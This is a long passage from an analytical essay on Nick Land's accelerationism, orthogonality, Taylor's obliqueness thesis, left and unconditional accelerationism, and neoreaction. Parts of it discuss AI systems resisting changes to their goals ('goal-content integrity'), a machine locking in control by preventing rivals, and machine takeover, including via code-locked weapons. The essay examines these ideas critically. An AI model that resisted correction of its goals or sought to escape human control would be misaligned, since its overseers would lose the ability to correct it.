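Land's list of drives also leaves one out. He mentions self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, but Omohundro and Bostrom also expected most advanced systems to protect their existing goals. A machine with the goal of making paperclips can predict that it will make fewer if that goal changes, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. If these drives are as universal as Land's argument requires, this one counts against his argument.

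Bostrom describes exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. If it already wants to become more compassionate, it might change its goals to do so. It might also delete part of a goal if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Omohundro also discussed unusual systems that would want to rewrite their own goals. In Bostrom's cases, though, the agent changes its goals for the sake of something it already wants, and none of them gives it a reason to adopt intelligence as the new goal.

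### Gandhi and the pill

People who believe in orthogonality often illustrate goal preservation with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to commit murder. He refuses because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do. In a later post, *Will-to-Think*, Land called the story "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought" and proposed a different pill. His version would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill is intelligent enough to understand them.

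Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He argues that people have no better guide than intelligence to what they ought to do, and he gives two reasons against refusing it. First, refusing is self-defeating, because anyone who stops to consider the matter is already relying on thought: "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding." Second, those who refuse will lose to those who accept, which makes refusal "(historically) unsustainable".

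Land describes the choice as Boolean, but Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to disturb his values. He could first spend some years studying ethics to better understand what it would mean to preserve or betray his values. If the pill comes in smaller doses, he could take one and see what happens.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written at length and with some sympathy about Land, grants that the pill is unrealistic. She thinks the story's point is still sound, because thinking hard about ethics also changes people's values in ways they did not foresee. This often happens, although some people think about ethics for years and conclude that they should keep the values they have. But someone who gives up meat after reading a philosopher can usually say which argument persuaded them, and would have agreed beforehand that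 a good argument should count. Gandhi does not know whether the pill would change his values through reasoning or simply by damaging his capacity for pity.

Gandhi could take the pill without trusting intelligence more than his values. Suppose, for illustration, that he expects to save 1,000 lives without it. With it, he would save 10,000 if his values survive and cause 10,000 deaths if they don't. If p is the chance that they don't, he can expect to save a net 10,000 × (1 − 2p) lives by taking the pill, which is more than 1,000 as long as p is below 45%. He should therefore take the pill if the risk is 30% and refuse it if the risk is 60%, in both cases because he wants people to live.

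Land's question about trust also conflates two kinds of guidance. It makes sense to trust intelligence on how to get what one wants. Land wants people to trust it on what is worth wanting too, but he and Bostrom disagree about whether intelligence helps with that. A poisoner who becomes more intelligent, for example, may get better at poisoning people without losing the desire to do it.

Land has a better case against people who would never examine their values. Taylor asks what arrangement of the stars a rabbit would prefer. A rabbit has no preferences about the stars, and human values may give almost as little guidance about minds and worlds unlike any that people have met. People would have to think about how to extend their values to these cases, and doing so may change those values.

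### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor set out a position between Land's and Yudkowsky's. She had once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later turned to making advanced AI safe. Land had spoken of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals without stating it precisely, so Taylor formulated it as the claim that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both this claim and the strong form of orthogonality. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

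She bases her case against convergence on the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent. Such an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The model does not specify which outcomes the agent should value or what it should believe about matters that no evidence can settle, so two ideal agents could disagree for ever.

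Taylor argues against strong orthogonality by pointing out that real agents only approach consistent preferences as they become more intelligent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three pence poorer. An intelligent agent is more likely to notice the circle and break it, so the structure of its preferences depends on its intelligence. This is a fair correction to the view that intelligence and goals are independent. But it is little help in predicting what the agent will want, because the agent can break the circle at any of three places, and a perfectly consistent agent can still want paperclips.

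Taylor's more fundamental argument concerns ontology. An ontology is a theory of what exists, and agents have to express their goals in terms of one. Evolution made people want food and social acceptance long before anyone knew any physics. A machine with the goal of making paperclips might likewise begin with the idea of a bent piece of wire that holds sheets of paper together, then learn to describe the world as quantum fields. The original goal doesn't specify whether a clip a few atoms wide or one in a simulation counts, so the machine would have to decide that in its later thinking. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for carrying old goals into a new ontology.

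Some changes in belief disrupt a goal more than others. People still wanted water after chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and the discovery raised doubts only about odd cases such as heavy water. By contrast, someone whose main aim is to please their ancestors' spirits cannot keep that aim unchanged after they stop believing in spirits. A goal such as "keep these people alive and well" seems closer to the water example in ordinary circumstances, but it becomes harder to interpret if a machine can copy their minds.

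Taylor also argues that we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. For example, an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella might consider rain and dry weather equally likely. The first row of the table gives the value it places on each result. The second row doubles the weight on rain and halves the value of each result in which it rains.

| Weight on rain and dry weather | Value of carrying the umbrella (rain, dry) | Value of leaving it (rain, dry) | Weighted totals |
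| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 6, 4 | 0, 8 | carry 10, leave 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 3, 4 | 0, 8 | carry 10, leave 8 |

The totals do not change, because each is a sum of weight times value, and doubling one factor while halving the other leaves their product the same. (Turning the weights into probabilities divides both totals in a row by the same number, which cannot change which is larger.) Someone who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether it considers rain twice as likely as dry weather or cares more about what happens in the rain. Taylor observes that Yudkowsky's alien uses the same trick, replacing a desire for paperclips with an unusual belief about who will pay for them. Everyone accepts that intelligence changes beliefs, and Taylor thinks that if beliefs and values are this hard to separate, intelligence is unlikely to leave values untouched.

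Taylor rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. If a program stores probabilities in one place and values in another, an engineer who can read it doesn't have to infer them from its choices. But today's neural networks aren't labeled this way, and human brains don't seem to divide neatly either. She adds that designs that try to enforce the division can fail, because a powerful search inside the system may produce a process with goals of its own. That would threaten the makers' goals, but it gives Land's position little support, because the new process could have almost any goal.

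Taylor guesses that values lie about three degrees off the diagonal, though she admits she is unsure what this number measures. She expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser to agree about most of the next million years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computing hardware, move living things into simulations or replace them with tiny machines, and send probes across the galaxy. They would differ over what she calls "luxury consumerism" in the distant future. This seems to underrate how much goals affect the choice of means. An AI that cared about the people on Earth would have a reason to start with another planet, or to ask them first.

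### Whether competition removes trivial goals

A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk since the late 2000s, offers a mechanism that Land mostly left implicit. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. It denies only that such a petty goal would last in machines that people train and that modify themselves and must compete with one another.

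The author argues that a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, would handicap a superintelligent machine. A paperclip is a human-scale concept, so the machine would have to keep translating between it and whatever its latest physics describes. It would also have to go on caring about paperclips after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident in its training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. The author expects rivals that aim directly at greater capability to win because they avoid these handicaps.

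The usual defence is that an intelligent paperclip maximiser would anticipate all this. If curiosity is useful, it will investigate things unrelated to paperclips, and it can delay making paperclips until its rivals are gone. The author accepts that it could behave this way for a while, but doubts that its motives would survive repeated upheavals.

The size of the handicap therefore matters, and nobody has measured it. As an illustration, a machine devoted purely to capability might grow by 5% a year, while the paperclip maximiser grows by 4.95% because it must also guard its goal. With a 14-year head start, the paperclip maximiser would be about twice its rival's size when the rival begins, and the rival would need more than 1,400 years to catch up. A larger handicap would shorten that time considerably, but if the handicap is small, a head start could decide the outcome long before selection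 has any effect.

It is also unclear whether selection favours intelligence. One commenter noted that ants are very successful without being clever, and argued that small software agents that replicate using few resources and copy useful tricks from one another might beat a few very intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The author answered that ants are not competing for control of the future, and that humans could wreck their environment if they were. That is a reasonable answer about ants, but the software agents would be competing for control, and they would evolve far faster than ants do.

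The author cites human beings as evidence that intelligence transforms goals. Evolution gave primates an urge to explore the next valley and to gain status, and those urges have since led to rockets, category theory and people "ruining their lives over chess". Intelligence does broaden goals, then, but human goals have not converged on intelligence as an end in itself. Even rich countries spend only a few per cent of their income on research, and much of that goes on curing diseases, which people want to do for familiar reasons.

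The author considers lock-in the strongest argument for the other side. A machine with a stupid goal would not need to win a long evolutionary contest if it could win once, early, and then prevent any rival from arising. The author replies that such a machine would always have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which takes intelligence. The author also doubts that messy neural networks could protect their goals perfectly, and finds it hard to believe that a mind able to conquer everything would fail to notice that its goal was an accident.

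Constant vigilance would require intelligence, but an agent can use intelligence forever without coming to value it for its own sake. A digital ruler could also guard against drift in ways animals cannot, by keeping copies of its original goal, comparing itself with them and restoring an earlier version when something had changed. Learning that its goal arose by accident would not necessarily change the goal either, just as parents who learn that evolution made them love their children do not usually love them less.

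Unlike Land, the author says what evidence would count against the theory. The theory would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if agents that pursue intelligence regularly lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. Researchers could test the second possibility on a small scale by running the two kinds of agents against each other.

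### If Land is right about how minds develop

Land argues that every sufficiently advanced machine ends up wanting only more intelligence. He dismisses the objection that this would doom humanity, saying that a frightening conclusion can still be true. That is correct, but the outcome could be terrible even if his forecast is true. Yudkowsky describes orthogonality as a claim about what minds can be like that doesn't imply paperclips are good, and Taylor says much the same about obliqueness.

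Land does offer a reason to approve. In another post that Taylor quotes, Land writes that even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence is "immanently 'good' (self-improving)", meaning good by a standard internal to the process. But by that test every goal is good, since making paperclips is good by the standard of making paperclips. People have a strong reason to value intelligence as a means, because they need it to pursue anything difficult, including an understanding of what is worth pursuing. They would need a further reason to value it above everything it might be used for.

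Pollack reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Land had written that it is futile to look outside nature for ultimate purposes, and Pollack objects that Land cannot know this. If Land is wrong, there may be higher purposes than intelligence. If he is right, nothing in nature obliges anyone to maximise intelligence either, and Pollack is free to choose the health and happiness of human societies as his goal. Land called such human priorities "monkey business", and Pollack answers that he is "with the monkeys". Pollack's claim that only God could supply a higher purpose would not convince most moral philosophers, but his argument for being free to choose his own goal does not depend on it.

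In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects that Land treats an outcome's inevitability as a justification for it. The charge fits *Will-to-Think* well. There, Land considers people who decide to think and people who decide not to, and asks, "Who's going to win?" Knowing which side would win would not show which side deserved to, unless one already believed that victory settles the matter.

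The selection-pressure post is more restrained than Land here. Its author warns that a superintelligence might be utterly indifferent to whether humans survive, but suggests that minds unlike ours could still produce understanding and beauty, so a future without humans at its centre need not be worthless. This claim about the moral worth of a successor needs its own defence, because a machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent might have no use for beauty.

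If all advanced minds end up with the same goal, as Land holds, the goals people first give them make no lasting difference, and effort put into those goals is wasted in the long run. If greater intelligence changes values but leaves them different from one another, as Taylor holds, a machine's first goals may still influence its later ones. Taylor compares this to steering a boat in a current, where the pilot has to allow for the current but can still choose among several places to land. Even if all advanced minds did converge, it could take a long time, and a machine that kept human goals for a century before outgrowing them would matter a great deal to the people alive then.

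## Accelerationists who rejected Land's conclusions

In September 2010, Goldsmiths, University of London, held a one-day symposium that Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) calls the first public event on accelerationism. Several of the speakers had learned a great deal from Land. Mark Fisher had been in the CCRU, and the philosopher Ray Brassier was co-editing Land's collected essays. Alex Williams had responded to the financial crash by calling for "a final nihilistic overcoming of humanism", in a passage quoted by e-flux. All three agreed with Land that capitalism breaks up old ways of life, that trying to restore them is a mistake, and that the universe was not made with people in mind. But none of them concluded that people should stand aside for machines.

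In the 1970s, the French Marxist Jacques Camatte described capitalism even more bleakly than Land later would, but drew the opposite moral. As Mackay and Avanessian summarise him, Camatte argued that capital had already escaped human control and turned people into passive parts of a machine. He concluded that they should refuse industrial production altogether and "leave this world". Land's view of what people should do about capitalism therefore does not follow from his description of it alone. He needs further premises, which people who knew his work well disputed.

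### Technology without capitalism

Fisher disputed the premise that capitalism drives technology forward. In his symposium talk, which Mackay and Avanessian's anthology includes as *Terminator vs Avatar*, he argued that Land had kept only half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory and left out their claim that capitalism must also restore some of the arrangements it dissolves, such as the family and the nation, or fall apart. Land treats this human side of capitalism as superficial and expects capital to discard it eventually, but Fisher thought capital could never do without it. He also pointed out that a few near-monopolies, such as Microsoft and Walmart, dominated the supposedly free market. Bill Gates had promised "business at the speed of thought", and Fisher replied that capitalism delivers thought at the speed of business. On this view, anyone who wants faster change has reason to want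 an alternative to capitalism.

Fisher did not want the left to give up modern technology. In 2011 the Conservative politician Louise Mensch mocked anti-capitalist protesters in London for using iPhones and queueing at Starbucks. Fisher took the taunt seriously because it implied that anyone who wants the products must also want the system that makes them. He thought people could want iPhones and still choose a different economic system.

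Williams and Nick Srnicek turned this thought into a programme, which the website Critical Legal Thinking published as *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They write that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". They argue that capitalism moves fast but always towards more capital, whereas real acceleration would include choosing where to go. Land's runaway growth does accelerate in the physicist's sense, since the growth itself gets faster, so their real objection is that nobody chooses its direction.

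They offer two kinds of evidence that capitalism misdirects technology. The first is the "marginally better consumer gadgetry" that companies were producing while they fought over patents. This evidence is much weaker now, because private companies have since built machines that can hold a conversation and write software. The second is working hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work three hours a day, but full-time employees in rich countries still work far longer. So capitalism may affect what technology is used for more than how fast it develops.

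Srnicek and Williams propose to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use. Their model is Cybersyn, which the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. As Williams describes it, a national network of telex machines fed a single mainframe computer, where software checked how factories were performing. The project also included an economic simulator and an operations room. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. A military coup ended the project the next year, before anyone could learn whether it could help run an economy in ordinary times.

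Srnicek and Williams's programme leaves people a great deal to decide. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies. They accept that planners cannot predict a policy's exact effects, and want them to estimate the likely range of results and adjust as they go. They also want a central authority under collective control, and allow some secrecy and exclusion. But they do not explain how ordinary people would overrule the planners, so it is unclear whose choices would count.

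In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, which Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted, Land calls the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". This follows from his definition of capital as whatever keeps feeding acceleration. By that definition, a successful Cybersyn would also have been capital, but Chileans could still have decided what their factories made.

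Land has a better objection when he describes the manifesto as a call for Leninism without the NEP. The New Economic Policy (NEP) was Lenin's partial return to markets in 1921, after seizing grain from peasants had helped ruin the economy. If even Lenin needed traders, Srnicek and Williams may need them as well. The history of computing supports both sides. The American government paid for the network that grew into the internet, but computers became cheap largely because companies competed for customers. Private ownership is therefore not necessary at every stage of technological development, but no country has yet shown that a modern economy can innovate for long without competitive markets.

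Land also observed that left accelerationism had "deconstructed itself back into traditional socialist politics", and Noys likewise finds that what remains of the movement on the left has become more sober. Srnicek and Williams's 2015 book *Inventing the Future* largely dropped the name and called for automation, a basic income and a shorter working week. These proposals are still attempts to decide what machines should be used for.

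### Brassier on who does the accelerating

Brassier criticized the philosophy underlying Land's politics. Immanuel Kant had argued that the mind gives experience its structure, so people can know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. Land reversed this account, arguing that human thought is produced by unconscious material processes, which he came to identify with capitalism. In his view, what people take to be knowledge of the world is a by-product of these processes and gives no reliable picture of them.

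This makes it hard to see how Land himself could know about the processes. *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (Lê, 2018) quotes Brassier's question from the Goldsmiths talk: "how can you simply circumvent representation" and speak of matter as it really is? Brassier thinks Land avoided answering it by no longer asking whether a theory was true, only whether it intensified the process.

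But intensifying something is an action, and in Land's theory no one can perform it. Xenogothic compares humanity to a car in which something else has its foot on the pedal, so urging the car to drive faster makes no sense. Brassier asks, "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?"

Taken literally, this is not much of a paradox. People who accept a general anaesthetic choose, without contradiction, to be unable to choose for a few hours. Land's followers could say they are doing the same on behalf of the species. But patients can still decide until the drug takes effect, and the anaesthetist needs their consent because the decision is theirs. An accelerationist who makes this comparison admits that human decisions matter now, and has to explain why people should stop making them.

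Land could also fall back on an ordinary theory about prices, investment and machines. Economists can test such a theory against evidence, so he would no longer face Brassier's question about knowledge. But if people can understand the process well enough to test a theory of it, they may also understand it well enough to interfere with it.

Brassier was at least as willing as Land to disappoint human vanity. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), he argued that philosophy must come to terms with the eventual extinction of all life, which cosmology predicts whatever anyone does. For Brassier, this is something to understand, and it gives nobody a reason to hurry extinction along. He also rejects the idea that capitalism is an inhuman force. In an interview that Lê quotes, he says that it runs on the ordinary psychology of traders, managers and shoppers, who are its "indispensable support system". (This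 was true when he said it, though Land expects machines to replace them.)

In his later work, Brassier gives human choice a larger role. Williams reports that Brassier regards freedom as a "cultural achievement" in which people make rules for good reasons and follow them instead of obeying their strongest impulse. Someone who keeps a promise after losing any desire to do so is free in this sense. This freedom does not depend on having a soul or a privileged place in nature, so Brassier can agree with most of what Land says against human self-importance and still think that people can govern themselves.

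### Negarestani and the labour of the inhuman

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani also took inspiration from Land, as O'Sullivan notes in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*. Negarestani thinks people should be willing to change humanity beyond recognition. He argued for this in *The Labor of the Inhuman* (2014) and again in December 2025 in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, a polemic for Triple Ampersand. He disagrees with Land about what "human" means, and therefore about what it would take to go beyond it.

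For Negarestani, being human in the sense that matters means taking part in the practice of making claims, giving reasons for them and changing them when the reasons turn out to be bad, rather than belonging to a biological species. Anyone who makes a claim takes on commitments they may not have foreseen. Someone who declares that all people are born free, for example, is committed to opposing slavery even if they own slaves. They have to free the slaves, withdraw the claim or find a relevant difference between slaves and other people, and others can demand that they do one of these.

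The same pressure applies to ideas about humanity. People once thought that reason belonged only to some nations or to one sex, and arguments helped to change that view. Negarestani calls this power of revision "the inhuman", because it can overturn whatever people currently think they are. He compares the present idea of humanity to a portrait drawn in sand. He says a wave may wipe out the portrait but a new one can be drawn, whereas Land wants the erasure to be final.

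If he is right, abolishing human reasoning would not surpass humanity. If a machine replaced people by force, nobody would have shown that the change was an improvement. Going beyond present humanity in a sense worth caring about means finding what is wrong with it and correcting that, which requires reasons.

The 2025 polemic adds several objections to Land's use of selection. One relies on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a child's toy, in which sieves let only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, but the toy selects them for their size, not their colour. Negarestani argues that, in the same way, finding clever firms or machines among capitalism's survivors would not show that capitalism selects for intelligence.

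Negarestani also disputes Land's argument about Pythia, Land's name for a machine superintelligence, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Land argued that if everything people want consistently leads through Pythia, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing.

Some of his earlier criticism is less convincing. Williams reports his argument that computers cannot match the continuous processes of nature because they work in separate steps and round off their numbers. In a system such as the weather, a tiny rounding error can grow until a long-range forecast is useless. But human forecasters face the same limit, and a machine does not need a perfect model of the world to outthink people.

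Lê defended Land against Negarestani in *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019). According to the Triple Ampersand polemic, Lê considers it dogmatic to require every intelligence to answer to norms that come from human language. Superior minds might expose human illusions better than any discussion could, though we can only find out by waiting. Chess gives this view some support, since grandmasters often cannot follow an engine's reasons for a move but accept that it was good when the engine wins. But chess players agree beforehand on what counts as winning, and there is no such agreement about what kind of future would be good, so a machine could prevail without settling that question.

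Negarestani calls the status of human a "normative entitlement", which any being that can bind itself by norms could acquire, whether or not it is *Homo sapiens*. He adds that it would then be wrong to use such a being as a tool. If a machine cannot bind itself by norms, calling it superintelligent and deferring to it is "coronation without jurisdiction". Infants cannot give reasons for anything, so he would need something other than this definition to explain why they matter.

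He accepts that some processes are beyond anyone's control, and he compares thinking with designing a steering gear rather than with a hand on the wheel. People can still build institutions in which others can challenge a decision, trace a mistake and reverse it. He argues that a takeover by a machine indifferent to reasons would not count as the fulfilment of human reason, however intelligent the machine was. His argument does not rule out such a takeover or guarantee that people will succeed in building these institutions.

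### Unconditional accelerationism and anti-praxis

Around 2017 a group of bloggers decided that left and right accelerationists were making the same mistake of wanting somebody in charge. In *Leviathan Rots*, Vincent Garton (2017), a doctoral student in political theory, called for a theory beyond "both the restoration of the state and its neocameralist multiplication". (Neocameralism is the neoreactionary plan to run states as companies.) These unconditional accelerationists (U/Acc) hold that no collective programme can steer the process for long. Land praised them in his 2017 essay, and many of them sympathised with the strand of neoreaction that wants to escape from states and does not expect to rule one.

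Edmund Berger gave the most detailed argument for this in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), an essay for the blog Synthetic Zero. Planners need to know what is happening in the society they manage. As trade and technology spur each other's growth, a society gains more parts and more connections between them, and finding a stable arrangement takes longer. Berger draws on the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who built devices called homeostats in the 1940s. When something disturbed a homeostat too much, it switched settings until it reached one that kept it stable. Connected homeostats kept disturbing one another, so they had to reach a combination of settings that kept them all stable.

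Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations. At about 200,000 combinations a second, they could try them all in two seconds. A hundred homeostats have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 140 digits, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Berger thinks planners face a search like this, even when planning is decentralised. They could make it easier by restricting the movement of people, goods and money and holding back new tools, but he thinks this is unlikely.

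These figures hold only if every homeostat affects every other one. If the hundred units form 25 separate groups of four, each group needs two seconds, and all of them can settle in under a minute even if the groups take turns. Ashby recognised that systems made of loosely connected parts adapt much faster. Air traffic controllers use the same principle when they divide the sky into sectors. The parts of an economy are never fully separate, as the spread of the 2008 banking crisis showed, so Berger has identified a real difficulty for planners, but not an impossibility. Governments were also more willing to restrict movement than he expected. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, they closed borders and kept billions of people at home.

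His argument also applies to machines. If complexity makes central control impossible, an artificial intelligence that tried to run the world would fail too, and that form of machine supremacy would not last. If a machine could manage the complexity by thinking faster, the obstacle is a lack of computing power, and people with better computers could partly overcome it too.

The bloggers call their practical doctrine anti-praxis. People on the left had complained that U/Acc had no praxis, or way of putting its theory into effect. Berger replied that he opposed only collective attempts to take control of the process. Individuals could still act, for instance by trading outside the state's reach or using encryption to avoid its supervision. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* also denies that anti-praxis means "Do nothing", a slogan it attributes to Land, and prefers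 Gilles Deleuze's advice to "make yourself worthy of the process". Garton told people to do as they like, but expected the results to serve ends other than their own. U/Acc therefore leaves individuals free to choose how they live, without telling them to help the machines, but denies that they can jointly choose where society is going.

The position still has defenders. *Anti-Politics and the Outside* (2025), an article in a Polish journal, presents it as a way for the left to rethink how capitalism shapes people. Xenogothic has compared asking for a praxis of accelerationism to asking for a praxis of gravity, since both theories describe something that happens anyway. But engineers use the theory of gravity to build bridges and put satellites into orbit, even though they cannot switch gravity off.

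A reader who replied to Berger on Synthetic Zero suspected him of presenting "an ontological claim masquerading as practical concern". Berger says collective control fails in the long run, and the reader agreed that every arrangement eventually breaks down. But people still have to live within arrangements while they last, and some last a long time. A dam will eventually silt up, but it may supply a city with electricity for a century first. Drawing on Brassier, the reader also argued that if people give up collective control, some smaller group will probably try to take control without telling them.

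## Neoreaction and the case against democratic control

Neoreactionaries believe somebody always rules, whatever the constitution says, and that a country is better off when everyone knows who that is. The movement began with Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin had been a libertarian, but came to think nobody would ever shrink the state, because it is worth too much to the people who run it. He wanted to give the state proper owners instead of trying to shrink it.

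Land gave the movement its other name in *The Dark Enlightenment* (Land, 2012), a series of online essays. He writes in the essays that where "the progressive enlightenment sees political ideals, the dark enlightenment sees appetites". On this view, voters want other people's money and politicians buy votes with it. Land developed these ideas in blog posts later collected as *Xenosystems*.

### The Cathedral and the ratchet

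Yarvin argues that the universities and the press, which he calls the Cathedral, are the real government of the United States. He doesn't think anyone coordinates them. In his account, professors and journalists compete for influence, and ideas that give them more of it tend to spread among them. The idea that a social problem needs a government programme, for example, creates work for experts on that problem. Officials, judges and voters get their opinions from these institutions, so Yarvin concludes that the institutions govern although nobody elected them. He traces their belief in equality and progress to the Puritans of New England, and regards it as a form of Christianity that no longer mentions God.

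Land thinks democracy cannot correct this, because it works as a "degenerative ratchet". *A Primer on Neo-Reaction*, First Things' review of *Xenosystems*, explains the mechanism. Votes and news coverage are supposed to show a government when it is doing badly, but once the government learns to shape public opinion, it can improve its ratings without improving anything else. Each attempted reform then gives it more to manage. Programmes also acquire defenders. American Republicans, for example, once opposed Medicare and now promise to protect it.

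American academics are well to the left of the public, and public opinion on race and homosexuality has moved toward their views. But policy has also moved right many times. The top American income tax rate fell from 91% in the early 1960s to 37% in 2018. Swedish governments cut public spending from about two thirds of national income in 1993 to about half, and won elections while doing so. States have also grown without democracy. Otto von Bismarck introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, when Germany's emperor appointed the government.

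Scott Alexander offered a rival explanation in Slate Star Codex's *We Wrestle Not With Flesh And Blood, But Against Powers And Principalities* (2013). He argues that technology has caused the largest political changes, such as the rise of Bronze Age god-kings after people took up farming. This explains changes that happened long before universities or newspapers existed. Professors may still affect which reforms a country adopts and when, but that is much less power than Yarvin attributes to them.

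### A state with shareholders

Yarvin named his alternative neocameralism, after the cameralists who advised German princes in the eighteenth century. It begins with an audit of who holds power now and how much they hold. Land gave Lê the example of *The New York Times*, which can make a company succeed or fail through its influence on politics. He proposed to "put a number on that" and turn it into something its holders could trade. Everyone with real power would receive shares in the state. The shareholders would elect a board, which would hire a chief executive and fire him if profits fell, and residents would be customers with no vote.

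The company would need no higher authority to protect its property. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Yarvin says that the US government already owns its territory in this sense. He says its title rests on "stable and exclusive military control" and that taxes are the rent.

The argument that such a company would govern well comes from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whom Land quotes. A king owns his country and can leave it to his children, but an elected politician controls it only for a few years. Suppose a forest yields $5 million a year if the ruler manages it carefully, or $40 million at once if he cuts it down. A politician with four years in office would get only $20 million from careful management, so he cuts it down. An owner who expects to keep the forest for good will leave it standing unless he discounts future income by more than 12.5% a year.

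The sums are right, but owners do not always expect to keep what they have. A king at war may need the $40 million now. Philip II of Spain, who inherited the largest empire in the world, defaulted on his debts four times. Elected politicians usually belong to parties that hope to govern again. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work on interest groups Land cites, also argued that a majority of voters will normally tax less than an autocrat, because voters earn their living in the economy they are taxing.

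Companies have governed countries before. The East India Company, which had shareholders and an elected board, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, and its shareholders protected neither the people there nor their own investment. Warren Hastings, the company's governor, reported that a famine in 1769 and 1770 had killed at least a third of the population. He also reported that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, because it had kept up the old level by force. In 1773 the company needed a large loan from the British government.

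A neoreactionary can correctly reply that the company faced no competition for its subjects. Econlib (2008) made the same point in answer to Yarvin. It argued that companies run tolerably well because competition removes the worst of them, not because they are efficient by nature, and that a company with the powers of the American government would not face that competition.

In 2007 Yarvin tried to show that even an all-powerful owner would rule well. He imagined Fnargl, an invulnerable alien who can kill anyone by snapping his fingers and wants only gold. Terrified people dig up little gold, so Fnargl would protect their lives and property and tax them at whatever rate brought in the most. He would have no reason to censor anyone, since no speech could threaten him. The argument works only while Fnargl needs human miners. If he had machines that dug better, he would gain more by mining the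 land that feeds the miners than by leaving it as farmland.

Yarvin saw a version of this problem in 2008, when he asked what a profitable state should do with residents who cost more than they pay and have nobody to support them. He proposed sealing them in solitary confinement with a virtual-reality headset, which he presented as a "humane alternative to genocide". He assumed these residents would be a minority, but if machines come to do most paid work, most people will be in that position. The profit motive, which was supposed to protect residents, will then give the state a reason not to support them.

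The army could ignore the shareholders. Yarvin proposed building cryptographic locks into the weapons so that they fire only with codes the shareholders control. In Econlib's *Edward Stringham writes* (2009), he claimed that "technology obviates loyalty". A reader there objected that generals had often fought each other for the revenues of undemocratic states, and that modern democracy had mostly ended this because soldiers all expect one another to obey the elected government. Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016), which defends neocameralism, concedes that shareholders could not enforce their votes without the locks.

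Such locks would remove a protection that has mattered in practice. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Soldiers with code-locked weapons could still refuse an order, but drones could not. The scheme would give control to whoever held the codes. That might be the shareholders, the engineers who maintain the system, or a machine that had taken it over.

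Yarvin's later defences of autocracy omit most of these mechanisms. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that Yarvin once conjectured that autocracy might go well under certain conditions, but now reassures people about Donald Trump even though Trump has met none of those conditions.

### Exit instead of voice

Customers' ability to leave is supposed to be the final check on the sovereign company. Land summarises the arrangement as "No voice, free exit" and quotes the libertarian Patri Friedman, who calls free exit "the only Universal Human Right".

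The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or country gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman did not think exit was better than voice. He became interested in the subject because Nigeria's railways stayed bad even as they lost business to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, leaving nobody to complain, and the state covered the losses, so exit weakened voice without improving the railways. He also noticed that rulers can use exit to get rid of their critics.

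Neoreactionaries would answer that a sovereign company has no treasury to cover its losses, so losing customers would hurt it. How much this protects a resident depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Suppose a nurse would lose the equivalent of $15,000 a year by moving, counting lower pay, a new language and the distance from her parents. The company can make her life up to $15,000 a year worse before she leaves. A programmer who can work from anywhere might tolerate a loss of only $1,000 a year.

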